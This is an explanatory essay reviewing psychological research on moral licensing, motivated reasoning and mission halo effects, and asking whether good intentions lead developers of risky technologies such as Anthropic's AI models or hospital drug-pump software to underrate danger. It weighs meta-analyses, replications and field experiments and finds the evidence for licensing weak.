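# Moral licensing and intention-based excuses among people building risky technologies

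## How could believing you mean well lead you to underrate a danger?

People who build dangerous technologies usually believe that they mean well, and psychologists have described several ways this belief could make them less careful. The best known is moral licensing, in which people behave worse after doing a good deed, or being reminded of one, than they otherwise would. This explanation is shaky because attempts to repeat the experiments behind it have often failed. Most of those experiments also concern small choices about charity, hiring and shopping, so they don't show whether an engineer or executive would be affected in a similar way when judging a serious hazard. Other explanations involve how people weigh evidence when they hope for a particular answer, or how they quiet their own conscience.

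A current case comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude and one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The prospectus for its first public sale of shares became public on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. The risks Anthropic listed include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. In the same document, the founders called the company "a deeply values-driven organization", and Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the danger.

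Any company selling shares in the United States has to list what could go wrong, so Anthropic's list alone is weak evidence of what people there believe. But they say much the same elsewhere. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions, puts it above 10% within a decade. Newport quotes him in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, where Hubinger adds that "Anthropic is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amodei has written of "those of us who wanted to handle it responsibly". In *Claude’s Constitution*, the company's statement of how its models should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues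 (2026) call building the technology anyway "a calculated bet", on the grounds that less careful developers would otherwise lead.

A bet can be dangerous and still be the right one to make. The question is whether people judge the odds less accurately because they see themselves as the responsible party. Financial incentives make that harder to answer. Anthropic told investors that it finds the safety of its models hard to assess and that it must keep releasing new ones to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). A company in that position would have a reason to underrate the danger even if nobody in it cared about doing good.

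### The candidate explanations

Suppose an engineer is in charge of releasing software that controls hospital drug pumps. She took the job because dosing errors kill people and she thinks the software will prevent many of them. Late in testing, worrying failures turn up, and she has to decide whether to delay the launch.

Last year she fought for an expensive alarm that nobody else wanted. If moral licensing is at work, that makes it easier for her to launch now. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, give two explanations. On the moral credits account, good deeds build up a balance she can draw on, so she knows that launching is wrong but feels she has earned it. On the moral credentials account, her record changes how she sees the launch. She reasons that someone who fought for that alarm isn't reckless, so the launch can't be reckless either. Merritt and colleagues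 suggest two ways to tell these apart, which are whether she still thinks badly of the act and whether the licence runs out. Credits run down with use, and using them makes her feel worse about herself. Credentials do neither, and they can cover any number of launches as long as each is ambiguous enough to seem innocent.

Moral licensing might also apply to people whose good deed still lies in the future. Merritt and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had only imagined helping someone, or had said what they would do in an ideal world, then gave or promised less. A later review that Effron co-wrote adds that planning to do good, or seeing members of one's own group do it, can be enough to produce the effect.

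The argument has a gap, though, because a pump's failure rate does not depend on anybody's motive. Credentials settle questions about motive, such as whether a manager fired a Black employee out of racism or because of poor work. For her record to lower her estimate of the danger, the engineer would have to infer "this is not dangerous" from "I am not careless", and the credentials account does not imply that she will. She might instead show moral consistency, the opposite of licensing, in which a good deed leads to more good behaviour. According to the review by Effron, licensing seems most likely when people take their good deed to show that they are not bad, but not that morality is central to who they are. A committed safety engineer may well take her record to show that morality is central to who she is, which would make licensing less likely.

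Motivated reasoning affects the estimate more directly. It means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, separates accuracy goals (wanting the right answer, whatever it is) from directional goals (wanting a particular answer). The engineer wants the software to be safe because patients are waiting for it. So she remembers the trials that went well and thinks of a reason to blame the failures on the test equipment. She believes that a neutral colleague would agree, which is the "illusion of objectivity" that Kunda describes. But people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a reasonable-looking case for it, and Kunda thinks that strong contrary evidence often forces them to give it up. The engineer can explain away an ambiguous log file much more easily than a pump that plainly delivers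 ten times the dose.

This can happen without good intentions. A bonus for launching on time would also give her a directional goal, because it creates a conflict of interest, in which someone who must judge impartially gains from one of the answers. But she may have less reason to be suspicious of her good intentions than of a bonus.

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people switch off self-reproach while keeping their moral standards. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, describes several, most of which could occur in a product launch meeting. People there might say that the software will save lives, that a rival's pump is worse, that management has signed off, or that the whole team agreed. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement*, an entry in a University of Texas glossary, gives a blunter example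 of comparing a product with something worse: "My product kills people, but not as many as cigarettes do." Bandura also describes officials who avoid asking obvious questions because they would rather not know the answers. In moral licensing, people excuse themselves by pointing to some other good deed or plan, whereas in moral disengagement the excuse can be the good purpose of the harmful act itself. Bandura's own examples include massacres, terrorism and executions, so it takes separate evidence to show that the same processes operate in ordinary product decisions.

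The last idea is the intention-based excuse, which claims that an act or risk is less blameworthy, or needs less checking, because the person meant well. It is an argument rather than a mental process, and it may be sound. The engineer might offer it to a review board or only to herself. It conflates the claim that she is less to blame if patients come to harm with the claim that the launch needs less scrutiny beforehand, and one can accept the first without the second. Merritt and colleagues report that observers sometimes excuse a doubtful act by someone with a good record, but are more reluctant to do so when the act is aimed at the observers' own group.

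### Four effects and one launch

"Good intentions weaken risk assessment" could mean that an engineer estimates the risk to be lower, tolerates more risk, runs fewer tests, or resists outside checks. These failures have different remedies.

A person's risk estimate is how likely and how bad they think a harm is, while their risk tolerance is how much of that risk they are willing to accept. Psychologists can measure the two separately. *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale* (Weber, Blais and Betz, 2002) presents a questionnaire that covers both how likely people are to do risky things and how risky they think those things are. In that study, differences in risk taking were associated with how much risk and benefit people saw, not with their attitude to the risk they saw. So a person who looks bold may see less danger or more to gain, and someone who believes in a mission could easily see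 more to gain.

In this example, the company's rule is to stop the launch if the software has at least a 1% chance of seriously harming a patient in a hospital's first year of use. The true chance is 5%. With 200 hospitals, that means serious harm at about ten, while the rule would allow fewer than two. The engineer can run simulations in which each trial represents one hospital's first year.

Suppose a tester runs 300 simulated trials of a piece of software and sees serious harm in 15 of them, or 5%. She reviews those 15, hoping to find that the software is safe, and finds reasons to blame the simulator for 13. She reports the remaining two as a 0.7% risk, and the launch goes ahead. Motivated reasoning seems the obvious explanation for the lower estimate.

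Or she counts all 15 and correctly reports 5%. Then she argues that the rule was meant for ordinary products, not one that will prevent thousands of dosing errors. The company raises the limit to 10% for this product and launches it. She estimated the risk correctly but became willing to tolerate more of it. Moral credits would work roughly this way, because a person who uses them still recognizes that the act is wrong.

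Trusting her team's care can also lead her to underrate the danger by running too few tests, say ten trials instead of 300. If the true chance of harm is 5%, all ten will pass about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). She then truthfully reports that she saw no harm in ten trials, and nobody has the figure above 1% that would stop the launch. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends to surgeons a simple rule that the statistician Hanley gave in 1983. If *n* trials pass without the event, one can be 95% confident that its chance is at most about 3 in *n*. For ten trials, that limit is 30% (26% by the exact calculation). To lower it to 1%, she would need 300 clean trials, and software with a true rate of 5% would pass all of those about once in five million attempts.

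Finally, suppose she runs all 300 trials and reads them fairly, but a fault in the simulator hides most of the failures. She sees two and reports a failure rate of 0.7%, as anyone would have. An outside reviewer with records from real wards would have caught the fault. But she either turns the reviewer away because she thinks a team this conscientious hardly needs one, or lets the reviewer in and doesn't believe the finding, so the launch goes ahead.

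Two of these launches rest on a reported figure of 0.7%, but her wishes lowered it only in the one where she explained the failures away. In the other, the faulty simulator would have fooled a cynic just as well. This matters for research. A study could give the same 300 results to well-meaning engineers and to indifferent ones, and ask each for an estimate. It would detect lower estimates, but it would miss a raised limit, which doesn't change the estimate; skipped tests, which happen before there are results to estimate from; and a refused review, which comes after the estimate.

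Anthropic's public risk estimates need the same careful reading. Its chief executive has put the risk from AI as a whole at 10% to 25%, which does not look like playing down the danger. But that figure is not an estimate for the next release of Claude, and it doesn't show how much risk the company will accept, how thoroughly it tests, or what it does when an outsider disagrees.

### What would count against the claim

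To test whether believing you mean well leads you to underrate danger, one could compare well-meaning builders with equally skilled builders who care less. If the well-meaning builders estimated danger as accurately, kept to the same limits, tested as much and accepted checks as readily, the claim would be doubtful. If they did better, that would be evidence of moral consistency. A list of disasters at idealistic companies proves little by itself, since companies without ideals have disasters too.

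People also misjudge risk for reasons that have nothing to do with what they want. *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025), a review of biases that might affect AI developers and policymakers, describes an experiment on bets. Participants could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance). They consistently preferred the first bet, though it was less likely to win. An engineer whose product can fail in many unlikely ways could underrate the total danger through the same mistake, whatever her intentions.

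Experimenters need a control group to separate such ordinary errors from the effect of meaning well. This group goes through the same procedure without the factor being studied, which shows what would have happened anyway. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, a review of the experiments, found that many of them lacked this neutral baseline. If people who recall a good deed give less to charity than people who recall a bad one, the first group may have felt licensed to give less, or the second may have given more to make amends.

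An effect size, written *d* or *g*, is the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Suppose indifferent engineers put the pump software's risk at 5% on average and well-meaning ones at 4.8%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Then *d* is 0.2, which could be a real bias but would be far too small to bring a 5% risk estimate under a 1% limit.

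Replication means running a study again with new participants to see whether the same result appears. Publication bias is the tendency for striking results to be published more often than null ones, which makes the average published effect too large. If twenty teams look for an effect that does not exist, on average one of them will seem to find it by chance at the usual statistical threshold, and that team is the most likely to be published.

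## Does a good deed make people behave worse afterwards?

Research on moral licensing began to grow quickly in 2001, when the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published three experiments on prejudice. They suspected that people who had already shown they weren't prejudiced would be more willing to say something that might look prejudiced.

In one experiment, some students read crude claims about what "most women" are like, which are easy to reject, while others read claims about "some women", which are harder to reject. All of them then said whether a stereotypically male job would suit a man or a woman better. Students who had the chance to reject the crude claims were more willing to favour a man.

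In another experiment by Monin and Miller, students chose among several job applicants, one of whom was clearly the best. For some students the best applicant was a woman or a Black man, so they could show a lack of prejudice just by picking the strongest candidate. For others it was a white man. The students then considered a different job in a workplace that sounded hostile to women or to Black people. Those who had already picked a woman or a Black man were more likely to say that this job suited a man or a white person. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that this answer might come from prejudice or from a wish to spare someone a miserable job.

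In the last experiment, the audience for the students' later answer knew nothing about their earlier choice. Students with a good record still gave more answers that could look prejudiced, which suggests that the licence came from how they saw themselves rather than their reputation with the audience.

### Saints, sinners and a neutral group

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) studied generosity rather than prejudice in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*. Nearly 50 students took part in one of their experiments, according to LiveScience's *Saints & Sinners Both Find Moral Balance*. Each student wrote a short piece about themselves using a set of flattering words (such as "generous"), unflattering words ("greedy") or neutral words ("keys"), then said how much they would give to charity. Students who used the flattering words pledged one fifth as much as those who used the unflattering ones.

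In a follow-up, some participants wrote about another person instead, and the effect appeared only when people wrote about themselves. In a third experiment, participants played a factory manager and decided how much to run costly pollution filters. Those who had just described themselves in flattering terms ran the filters less.

Sachdeva and colleagues think people weigh how moral they feel against what they would give up by doing good. Someone who feels good about themselves can skip a donation, while someone who feels bad gives more to make up for it, which psychologists call moral cleansing. Cleansing alone could produce a gap between "saints" and "sinners", so a test of licensing has to compare the "saints" with the neutral group. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) put the original effects on that comparison at *d*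 = 0.62 and 0.59. Those are more than medium-sized, but they came from groups of 14 to 17 people, and the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. Blanken and colleagues repeated the procedure three times, with 105 students, 150 students and 940 online workers, and found no licensing in any of them.

The evidence for cleansing is somewhat better on average. Ferguson and colleagues pooled experiments in which some people first did, recalled or imagined something bad. In the experiments that then measured something good, such as giving to charity, these people did more of it than a control group (*g* = 0.27). But cleansing starts from guilt, and it is not obvious that people who believe they mean well feel guilty.

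### How the average shrank

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31. The studies averaged only about 81 participants each, but an experiment needs roughly 330, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The average study was therefore far too small to find the effect reliably even if it existed, which makes a long run of positive results look suspicious. The review also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

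Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing*, added more studies and got almost the same average, 0.32. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, went through both sets of data and found that Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had entered one effect of about 0.5 as 3.2 and 3.5, because the experimenters had mislabeled standard errors. After fixing such errors and merging results from the same participants, Kuper and Bott had 76 results averaging 0.27.

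They then corrected for publication bias in two ways. The first, PET-PEESE, uses the fact that small studies give noisy results. If researchers published everything, small studies would scatter evenly around the true effect. If disappointing results go unpublished, the small studies that remain will show bigger effects than the large ones. The method fits a line through this pattern and extends it to an imaginary study with no noise. For moral licensing, this gave an estimate of *d* = -0.05, which is essentially no effect.

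The three-parameter selection model instead estimates the average effect, the spread of effects, and how much less often non-significant results get published. It estimates all three together to allow for the missing studies. The average effect was 0.18, which is small but distinguishable from zero. Kuper and Bott thought -0.05 could be too low and 0.18 too high. Either way, the effect is much weaker than the 0.31 that earlier researchers had relied on.

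### Does it depend on the kind of act?

An average near zero could mean that licensing in some situations cancels out its opposite, moral consistency, in others. Earlier reviewers had counted only studies whose authors expected licensing, which biased the average towards licensing. Ferguson and colleagues also included "foot-in-the-door" studies, in which an experimenter asks for a small favour and later for a bigger one. In one from 1979, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were then more likely to sign up to give blood.

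The average effect across 217 results from 31,242 people was 0.04, which Ferguson and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. But the results differed sharply between types of study. In foot-in-the-door studies of helping and giving, people who had done a small good deed did more good afterwards (*g* = -0.44, where a minus sign means people behaved consistently). Correcting for unpublished results did not shrink this effect.

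Licensing appeared reliably only when experimenters measured bad behavior, such as cheating, where the effect was *g* = 0.25. When they measured good behavior, such as donating, the effect was 0.03, excluding foot-in-the-door studies. So a good deed might make people slightly more likely to cheat without making them less likely to give. Even the increase in cheating is doubtful, since Kuper and Bott's two correction methods reduced the 0.25 to -0.04 and 0.004. Ferguson and colleagues don't treat those corrected figures as the true values, but they advise researchers to assume that the real effect is smaller than 0.25.

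They also used the data to test moral credits against moral credentials. If the engineer who fought for an expensive alarm on hospital drug pumps then pads her travel expenses, only credits could license it, because her record on alarms has no bearing on whether the expenses are honest. If she approves pump software after unclear test results, either account could apply. If she hides results showing that the pumps overdose patients, neither should, because the act is plainly wrong and makes her a hypocrite about what she fought for.

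| Later act | Moral credits | Moral credentials | Average in Ferguson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a different area from the good deed | Licensing | No effect | 0.17 (licensing) |
| Ambiguous, in the same area | Licensing | Licensing | -0.16 (consistency) |
| Plainly wrong, in the same area | No effect | No effect | 0.25 (licensing) |

The credits account fit the results only when the later act was in a different area from the good deed, and even that difference between areas disappeared once Ferguson and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. The credentials account failed in every comparison. However, the test was rough because it counted any failure to do good as ambiguous and any bad act as plainly wrong. It therefore counted Monin and Miller's hiring choices as plainly wrong, although they were designed to be ambiguous. Because of this problem, Ferguson and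 colleagues sorted the studies again by whether participants had a plausible innocent excuse. The average effects were then close to zero, both where credits should license people to behave worse and where credentials should.

Ferguson and colleagues also found no reliable difference between experiments that drew attention to people's moral identity and experiments that drew attention only to the deed. This weakens one reason for thinking that committed people are safe from licensing. Effron and his co-author had suggested that people keep behaving well after a good deed when it makes morality feel central to who they are. National Geographic's *Our moral thermostat* reports a similar idea from Sachdeva, that people with higher standards are more likely to keep doing good. A dedicated safety engineer may still be less prone to licensing than a student in a laboratory, but the pooled experiments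 don't show it.

### Running the experiments again

Correction methods rest on assumptions about what is missing, so repeating the experiments is a more direct check. Many Labs 3 repeated Monin and Miller's experiment with more than 3,000 participants and found the effect, but at *d* = 0.15, about a sixth of the original 0.87, according to Ferguson and colleagues. Kuper and Bott also report that Jan Urban and colleagues tried, with 1,274 people, to repeat a well-known result in which people who had shopped for green products went on to cheat and steal more, but found no such effect.

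In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the hiring experiment in which students chose among several applicants. Their study was a registered report, in which reviewers judge the plan before anyone collects data, so the researchers can't adjust it to suit the results. Peer Community In Registered Reports' record of the review, *Revisiting moral licensing*, lists three rounds of comments before approval.

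In Xiao and colleagues' online study of 932 American participants, the effect for ethnicity was between 0.02 and 0.08. For gender the effect was reversed, at between -0.38 and -0.50, so people who had been able to pick a woman for one job were less inclined to favour a man for the next. They also found no evidence that credentials work better within the same area, which the theory requires them to do.

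In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues chose studies to replicate at random, which addresses the complaint that replicators go after famous or weak-looking ones. They narrowed 224 articles to about 110 experiments that they could run online. Twenty-two doctoral students each repeated one, with 2.5 times the original number of participants, a plan fixed in advance and a fellow student checking the work. The team dropped one study from the main count because its materials had changed meaning over the years. Some of the others tested two effects, so the project ended with 25 findings.

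In the original studies, 73% of the findings showed licensing, 4% showed consistency and 24% showed neither. When the studies were replicated, 8% showed licensing, 20% showed consistency and 72% showed neither. The 8% represents two findings, one of which fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Donnelly and colleagues presented these results in conference slides, and no journal version seems to have appeared since.

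The two surviving cases of licensing involved dishonest reporting of income and a set of immoral acts. The five cases of consistency all involved charity or the environment. This fits the pattern Ferguson and colleagues found, in which licensing appears, if at all, when people do something bad rather than when they fail to do something good, but two cases are too few to confirm it.

The slides also suggest why the original studies looked more convincing than they were. If the replications measured the true effects, the median original study had only an 11% chance of detecting the effect it tested for. The replication pointed in the same direction as the original in 16 of 25 cases (64%), which is only weak evidence for the original findings, since 25 coin flips would produce at least 16 heads about 11% of the time.

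### Being watched

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, offer an explanation that would preserve part of the theory. They collected 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and examined whether other people could see what the participants did. In some experiments, participants answered alone or online. In others, they sat in a shared laboratory or classroom where nobody paid them particular attention. In a few, they gave their answers directly to the experimenter or knew that someone would see them.

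The moral licensing effect was *g* = 0.65 when someone was clearly watching, or 0.51 after correction for publication bias. When nobody was watching, it was 0.13, or -0.01 after correction. In the shared rooms, it also fell to about zero after correction.

This points to reputation more than self-image. If a good deed licensed people by raising their opinion of themselves, it should work just as well in private, because someone who gives money in secret still knows they gave it. But a good deed improves someone's reputation only if others see it. Rotella and colleagues suggest that a good reputation is easier to keep than to earn, so someone who has one can behave slightly worse before others think badly of them.

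Reputation could also explain the failed replications. Psychologists have moved many of their experiments online, where participants complete surveys alone and have nobody to impress. In Rotella and colleagues' data, before any correction, the effect was 0.30 in experiments done in person and 0.07 in those done online. Donnelly's students ran all their replications online, and Xiao and colleagues also used an online platform, so both may have failed to find licensing because their participants had no audience.

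The evidence for this explanation is thin. Only 11 results, with 546 participants in total, came from experiments where people were explicitly watched. With about 50 people per result, a typical study would detect an effect only about 40% of the time, even if the true effect were 0.5. The corrected estimate is 0.51, with a margin of error running from 0.00 to 0.79. The experiments also differed in many ways besides the presence of an audience, and Rotella and colleagues say that comparisons of this kind can't establish what causes the difference.

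Experiments that varied the audience have had conflicting results. Monin and Miller found licensing in front of people who didn't know about the earlier good deed, which a theory based on reputation doesn't easily explain, although the meta-analyses list a sample of just 21 for that result. Ferguson and colleagues describe one team that found licensing only when both acts were public, and another that found it only when the later act was private. When Ferguson and colleagues compared studies with one audience to studies with two, they found no reliable difference. Xiao and colleagues measured how much participants generally worried about their reputation, and found no evidence that credentials changed the link between that worry and participants' answers.

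Another explanation is that most of the original findings were false positives, published because of publication bias. Rotella and colleagues' figures also fit this explanation, since the average effect size was 0.26 in published experiments and 0.02 in unpublished ones. Blanken and colleagues' first two attempts to repeat Sachdeva's work, which tested students rather than anonymous online workers, fit it too. Donnelly and colleagues leave open whether the effects are false or just much smaller than people thought.

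False positives are the better explanation for now, because they require only small samples and selective publication, and researchers have documented both. The case for reputation rests on 11 small results, none from a study designed to test it. Reputation could still be the explanation, and a large experiment that randomly assigned people to act alone or in front of someone could do a lot to settle the matter. Whether a good deed makes people behave worse at all is also unsettled. *Moral Accounting and Real Effort* (Feess, Sarel and Schilling, 2026), a study of how people balance one moral decision against the next, describes the evidence as mixed.

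### What carries over to dangerous technology

Nearly all of this research concerns small acts by students and online workers who pledged a few dollars, rated imaginary job applicants or had a chance to cheat a little. Ferguson and colleagues left out decisions by organisations and counted only studies that measured both acts in a single session. We therefore can't tell from their averages whether licensing occurs in companies and charities, whether a good deed still licenses someone a year later, or whether a career spent on safety does so.

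None of the experiments above measured how people judge risk, and Donnelly and colleagues' list of outcomes doesn't include it either. Participants chose whom to hire, how much to give, what to buy and how much income to report. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein's experiment on doctors is closer to professional life, but they asked how acceptable gifts from drug companies were, not how dangerous.

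Sachdeva's factory scenario comes closest to an industrial hazard. Participants decided how much to run the filters, but they did not estimate how much damage the smoke would do. A manager could run the filters less while knowing exactly what would come out of the chimney. In the terms of the drug-pump example, that is a change in risk tolerance without a change in the risk estimate.

If reputation matters, the engineer who fought for the alarm might feel freer to skip a test in front of colleagues who already consider her careful, but she would be no more likely to misread the results of the tests she did run. To test whether a good record changes how people read results, an experimenter would have to remind only some participants of their past good deeds, then show everyone the same failure data.

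## Do organisations with a moral mission behave worse?

The laboratory experiments on moral licensing mostly concern a person's own good deeds. At work, the good deed is often the employer's. Someone at a company that gives to charity might feel that some of the credit is hers, even if she had no part in the giving. Two teams of researchers tested whether that feeling makes employees cheat. Both hired people for real online jobs, told some of them about the employer's good works and counted how many cheated, but they got opposite results.

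### Two field experiments

List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 workers and found that the share who shirked rose by a relative 24% when the employer advertised its good works. For example, if 25 workers in 100 would have shirked without the message, about 31 would with it.

Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an earlier version of the research, a 2017 working paper. List and Momeni recruited more than 3,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to transcribe text from images. They paid part of the wage in advance, so a worker could take the money and leave, or skip an image by reporting it as unreadable. Some workers read that the firm would donate to UNICEF's education programmes. List and Momeni reported 20% more shirking overall, a smaller effect than in the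 later version, which had fewer workers. Cheating rose most, by 30%, when the firm said it was donating on the workers' behalf.

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, used the same website to hire 697 people for a different job, which was to call five phone numbers for an eyewear company and leave a voicemail at each. The experimenters secretly owned the numbers and made sure nobody answered, so they knew which messages each worker had left. About 45% of workers reported making all five calls but attempted none.

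Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold. The rest read that customers got a second pair free. Some workers in each group also signed a pledge to report their calls honestly. Among those who didn't sign, workers with the charitable employer falsely reported an average of 0.65 fewer voicemails out of five than the other workers. The pledge alone reduced false reports by 0.54, and combining it with the charity message reduced them little more than either did alone. But neither the message nor the pledge stopped workers from claiming bonuses for customer interviews that had never happened, a more blatant lie because they had to invent the customer's answers.

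A larger experiment gave weaker support for the same conclusion. Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, hired 3,907 people to copy information from five websites into forms. When the employer said it gave 5% of its profits to the community and the environment, 18.8% of workers skipped at least one form, compared with 22.0% of those who read no such message. That gap could be due to chance, and it became statistically significant in the full sample only after Burbano and Chiles adjusted for differences between workers, including how long each took to do the job. That adjustment is questionable because skipping a form saves time. The effect was clearer when they left out workers who had barely looked at the message. They found no sign in either analysis that the employer's giving made workers more likely to cheat.

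### Why the results might differ

Burbano and Chiles think the wording matters. They point out that List and Momeni's main results were statistically significant only when the firm said it was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Perhaps people feel licensed only when they can count the gift as their own. In a survey of about 200 full-time employees, Burbano and Chiles found that hearing about the free glasses for children did not make people more likely to feel they were doing good themselves. Those who believed in the employer's good works said they would feel worse about lying to it.

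This explanation is plausible but needs a direct test, because one message can produce a significant result and another a non-significant one even when their effects are nearly the same size.

Burbano and Chiles also found that workers who said they volunteered and donated more were more likely to cheat. In the larger experiment, they were three percentage points more likely to skip a form and four points more likely to claim a false bonus. This would fit the idea that people use their own good deeds to excuse cheating, but not their employer's. The workers might instead have exaggerated their charity because they felt bad about cheating, so Burbano and Chiles asked them again four months later under a different employer's name. About half replied, and their answers were mostly the same. But people who lie about finishing a job may also lie about volunteering, and they may have given the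 same false answers both times.

Money could explain the difference too. List and Momeni's message gave the size of the donation as a percentage of the wage bill, which may have led workers to think about pay they weren't getting. The eyewear company's gift came out of its sales. In another experiment that Chicago Booth describes, List and Momeni lowered wages and spent more on charity. Cheating rose by 25% when 5% of the wage went to charity, and by 53% when 29% did. List and Momeni attribute the increases to licensing, but lower pay might make people cheat more by itself.

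Workers may also react badly if they think an employer is using charity to get more work out of them. Chicago Booth reports an experiment by Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier in which temporary workers wrote advertising slogans. 61% completed an optional second round when no donation was offered, compared with 52% when one was. The experiment measured effort rather than honesty, but it gives another reason why publicising good works could backfire even without moral licensing.

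An experimenter could settle much of this by testing both messages in one job, with the same pay and the same chances to cheat. They would have to use another website, because the original, Amazon Mechanical Turk, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its page *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*.

Even a clear answer would apply only partly to dangerous technology. In these experiments the cheating harmed the employer, and people may dislike cheating an employer they admire. A faulty drug pump, however, harms patients. An engineer who admires the pump's manufacturer might report her expenses honestly and still keep quiet about test failures that would embarrass the company. Neither team tested that kind of loyalty or asked workers to judge a risk.

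### Companies that do better than expected

In 2013, Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong published a study that looked for licensing in the records of 49 Fortune 500 companies. Those with better records of social responsibility went on to behave more irresponsibly. The link was stronger when the chief executive made a public display of being moral. Ormiston and Wong explained the pattern with moral credits.

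The records fit other explanations equally well. A company that expects a scandal has good reason to start giving to charity beforehand, and a chief executive may display virtue in public for the same reason. Famous companies also attract more praise and more complaints than obscure ones. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as size, but they can't randomly assign companies to be good. Company records also don't show whether the same executive approved both the good works and the later harm.

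*Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, a paper in *Organization Science*, combines company records with experiments. The researchers calculated a social target for each company from its own past performance and that of its peers, not from goals its managers had announced. Companies above the target tended to do less good and more harm the following year, while companies below it tended to improve.

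The paper's supplement, *Managerial Moral Self-Regulation and the Microfoundations of Corporate Social (Ir)Responsibility*, reports checks covering more than 7,000 yearly company records. Each point above the target was associated with a rise of about 0.5 to 1 point in the company's irresponsibility score the next year and a fall of about 0.1 to 0.2 points in its score for good works. The figures depended on which differences between companies, industries and years the researchers controlled for.

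Some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a company's conduct never changes and deserves a rating of 60, but its actual rating varies between 55 and 65 because of luck and imperfect measurement. Its rating will probably fall after a year at 65 and rise after a year at 55, so the company would seem to slack off after doing well and make amends after doing badly.

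The researchers repeated the analysis with RepRisk, an index of companies' exposure to scandals, and got a similar result. But they used the same index to pick out companies with unusually clean records and to measure what happened to them next, so this check is open to the same problem. Differences between companies are better evidence that managers' choices played a part. Under chief executives who valued achievement and control, companies above the target slackened more, and companies below it did less to increase their good works. Where short-term investors limited what managers could do, both responses were weaker. Random fluctuations in the ratings would not obviously produce these differences.

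The experiments avoid the problem by assigning people at random. In one, with 415 participants, the researchers told some people that a company's social performance was good, told others that it was bad, and told a control group nothing about it. Participants then decided how much to donate and how much to pollute. Those told it was good scored 43 on the measure of pollution, compared with 36 in the control group (*d* ≈ 0.34), but donated as much as the control group. This matches the laboratory evidence, in which licensing appears, if at all, when people can do something bad rather than just fail to do good.

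A manager who hears that the company is ahead of its target might reasonably conclude that it has room to pollute a little more, even if she doesn't feel virtuous. The researchers tested whether the effect came from how good participants thought the company's image was, but for pollution this link became statistically significant only after they removed 13 extreme answers. Participants also chose how much pollution to accept, so the result is evidence about their tolerance for risk, not their estimates of how harmful the pollution was.

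### The mission halo

Doing good is the main business of charities and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and their staff may come to idealise the cause, the organisation's values and one another. This is the mission halo, which researchers who study charities call the "NGO halo effect". Unlike moral licensing, it does not require a prior good deed, because it rests on a standing belief that the organisation and its people are good.

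De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein, in *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, describe three ways it could lead to misconduct:

- **Moral justification** starts from the cause. A charity might exaggerate how many people it has helped because the resulting grant will feed children.
- **Moral superiority** starts from the organisation's values. Staff might ignore a law or an outside standard because they consider their own principles better.
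- **Moral naivety** starts from the people. A charity might let one employee handle all the cash because nobody who works there would steal.

In an earlier study, Isabel de Bruin Cardoso and other colleagues conducted 34 interviews and collected 151 cases of unethical behaviour. They traced 22% of the cases to moral justification, 25% to moral superiority and 45% to moral naivety.

Moral justification, the largest category, is also the furthest from moral licensing. It is a form of moral disengagement, in which people excuse a harmful act by pointing to its purpose. Moral superiority is closer to moral credentials, although it rests on the organisation's values rather than on any one person's record. In moral naivety, people trust their colleagues and don't look for problems, so they may see nothing to excuse. In the drug-pump example, the engineer shows moral naivety if she skips tests or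 turns away an outside reviewer because she trusts her team.

However, these percentages describe how the researchers explained the cases, not how often a mission halo causes misconduct. De Bruin Cardoso and her colleagues sorted the cases themselves, and someone else might have attributed the employee's control of all the cash to a shortage of staff. They also started from cases in which something had gone wrong. To find out whether the halo makes misconduct more likely, they would also need to know how often people idealise their organisation and nothing goes wrong. Testing whether charities behave worse than ordinary businesses would require comparable cases from both.

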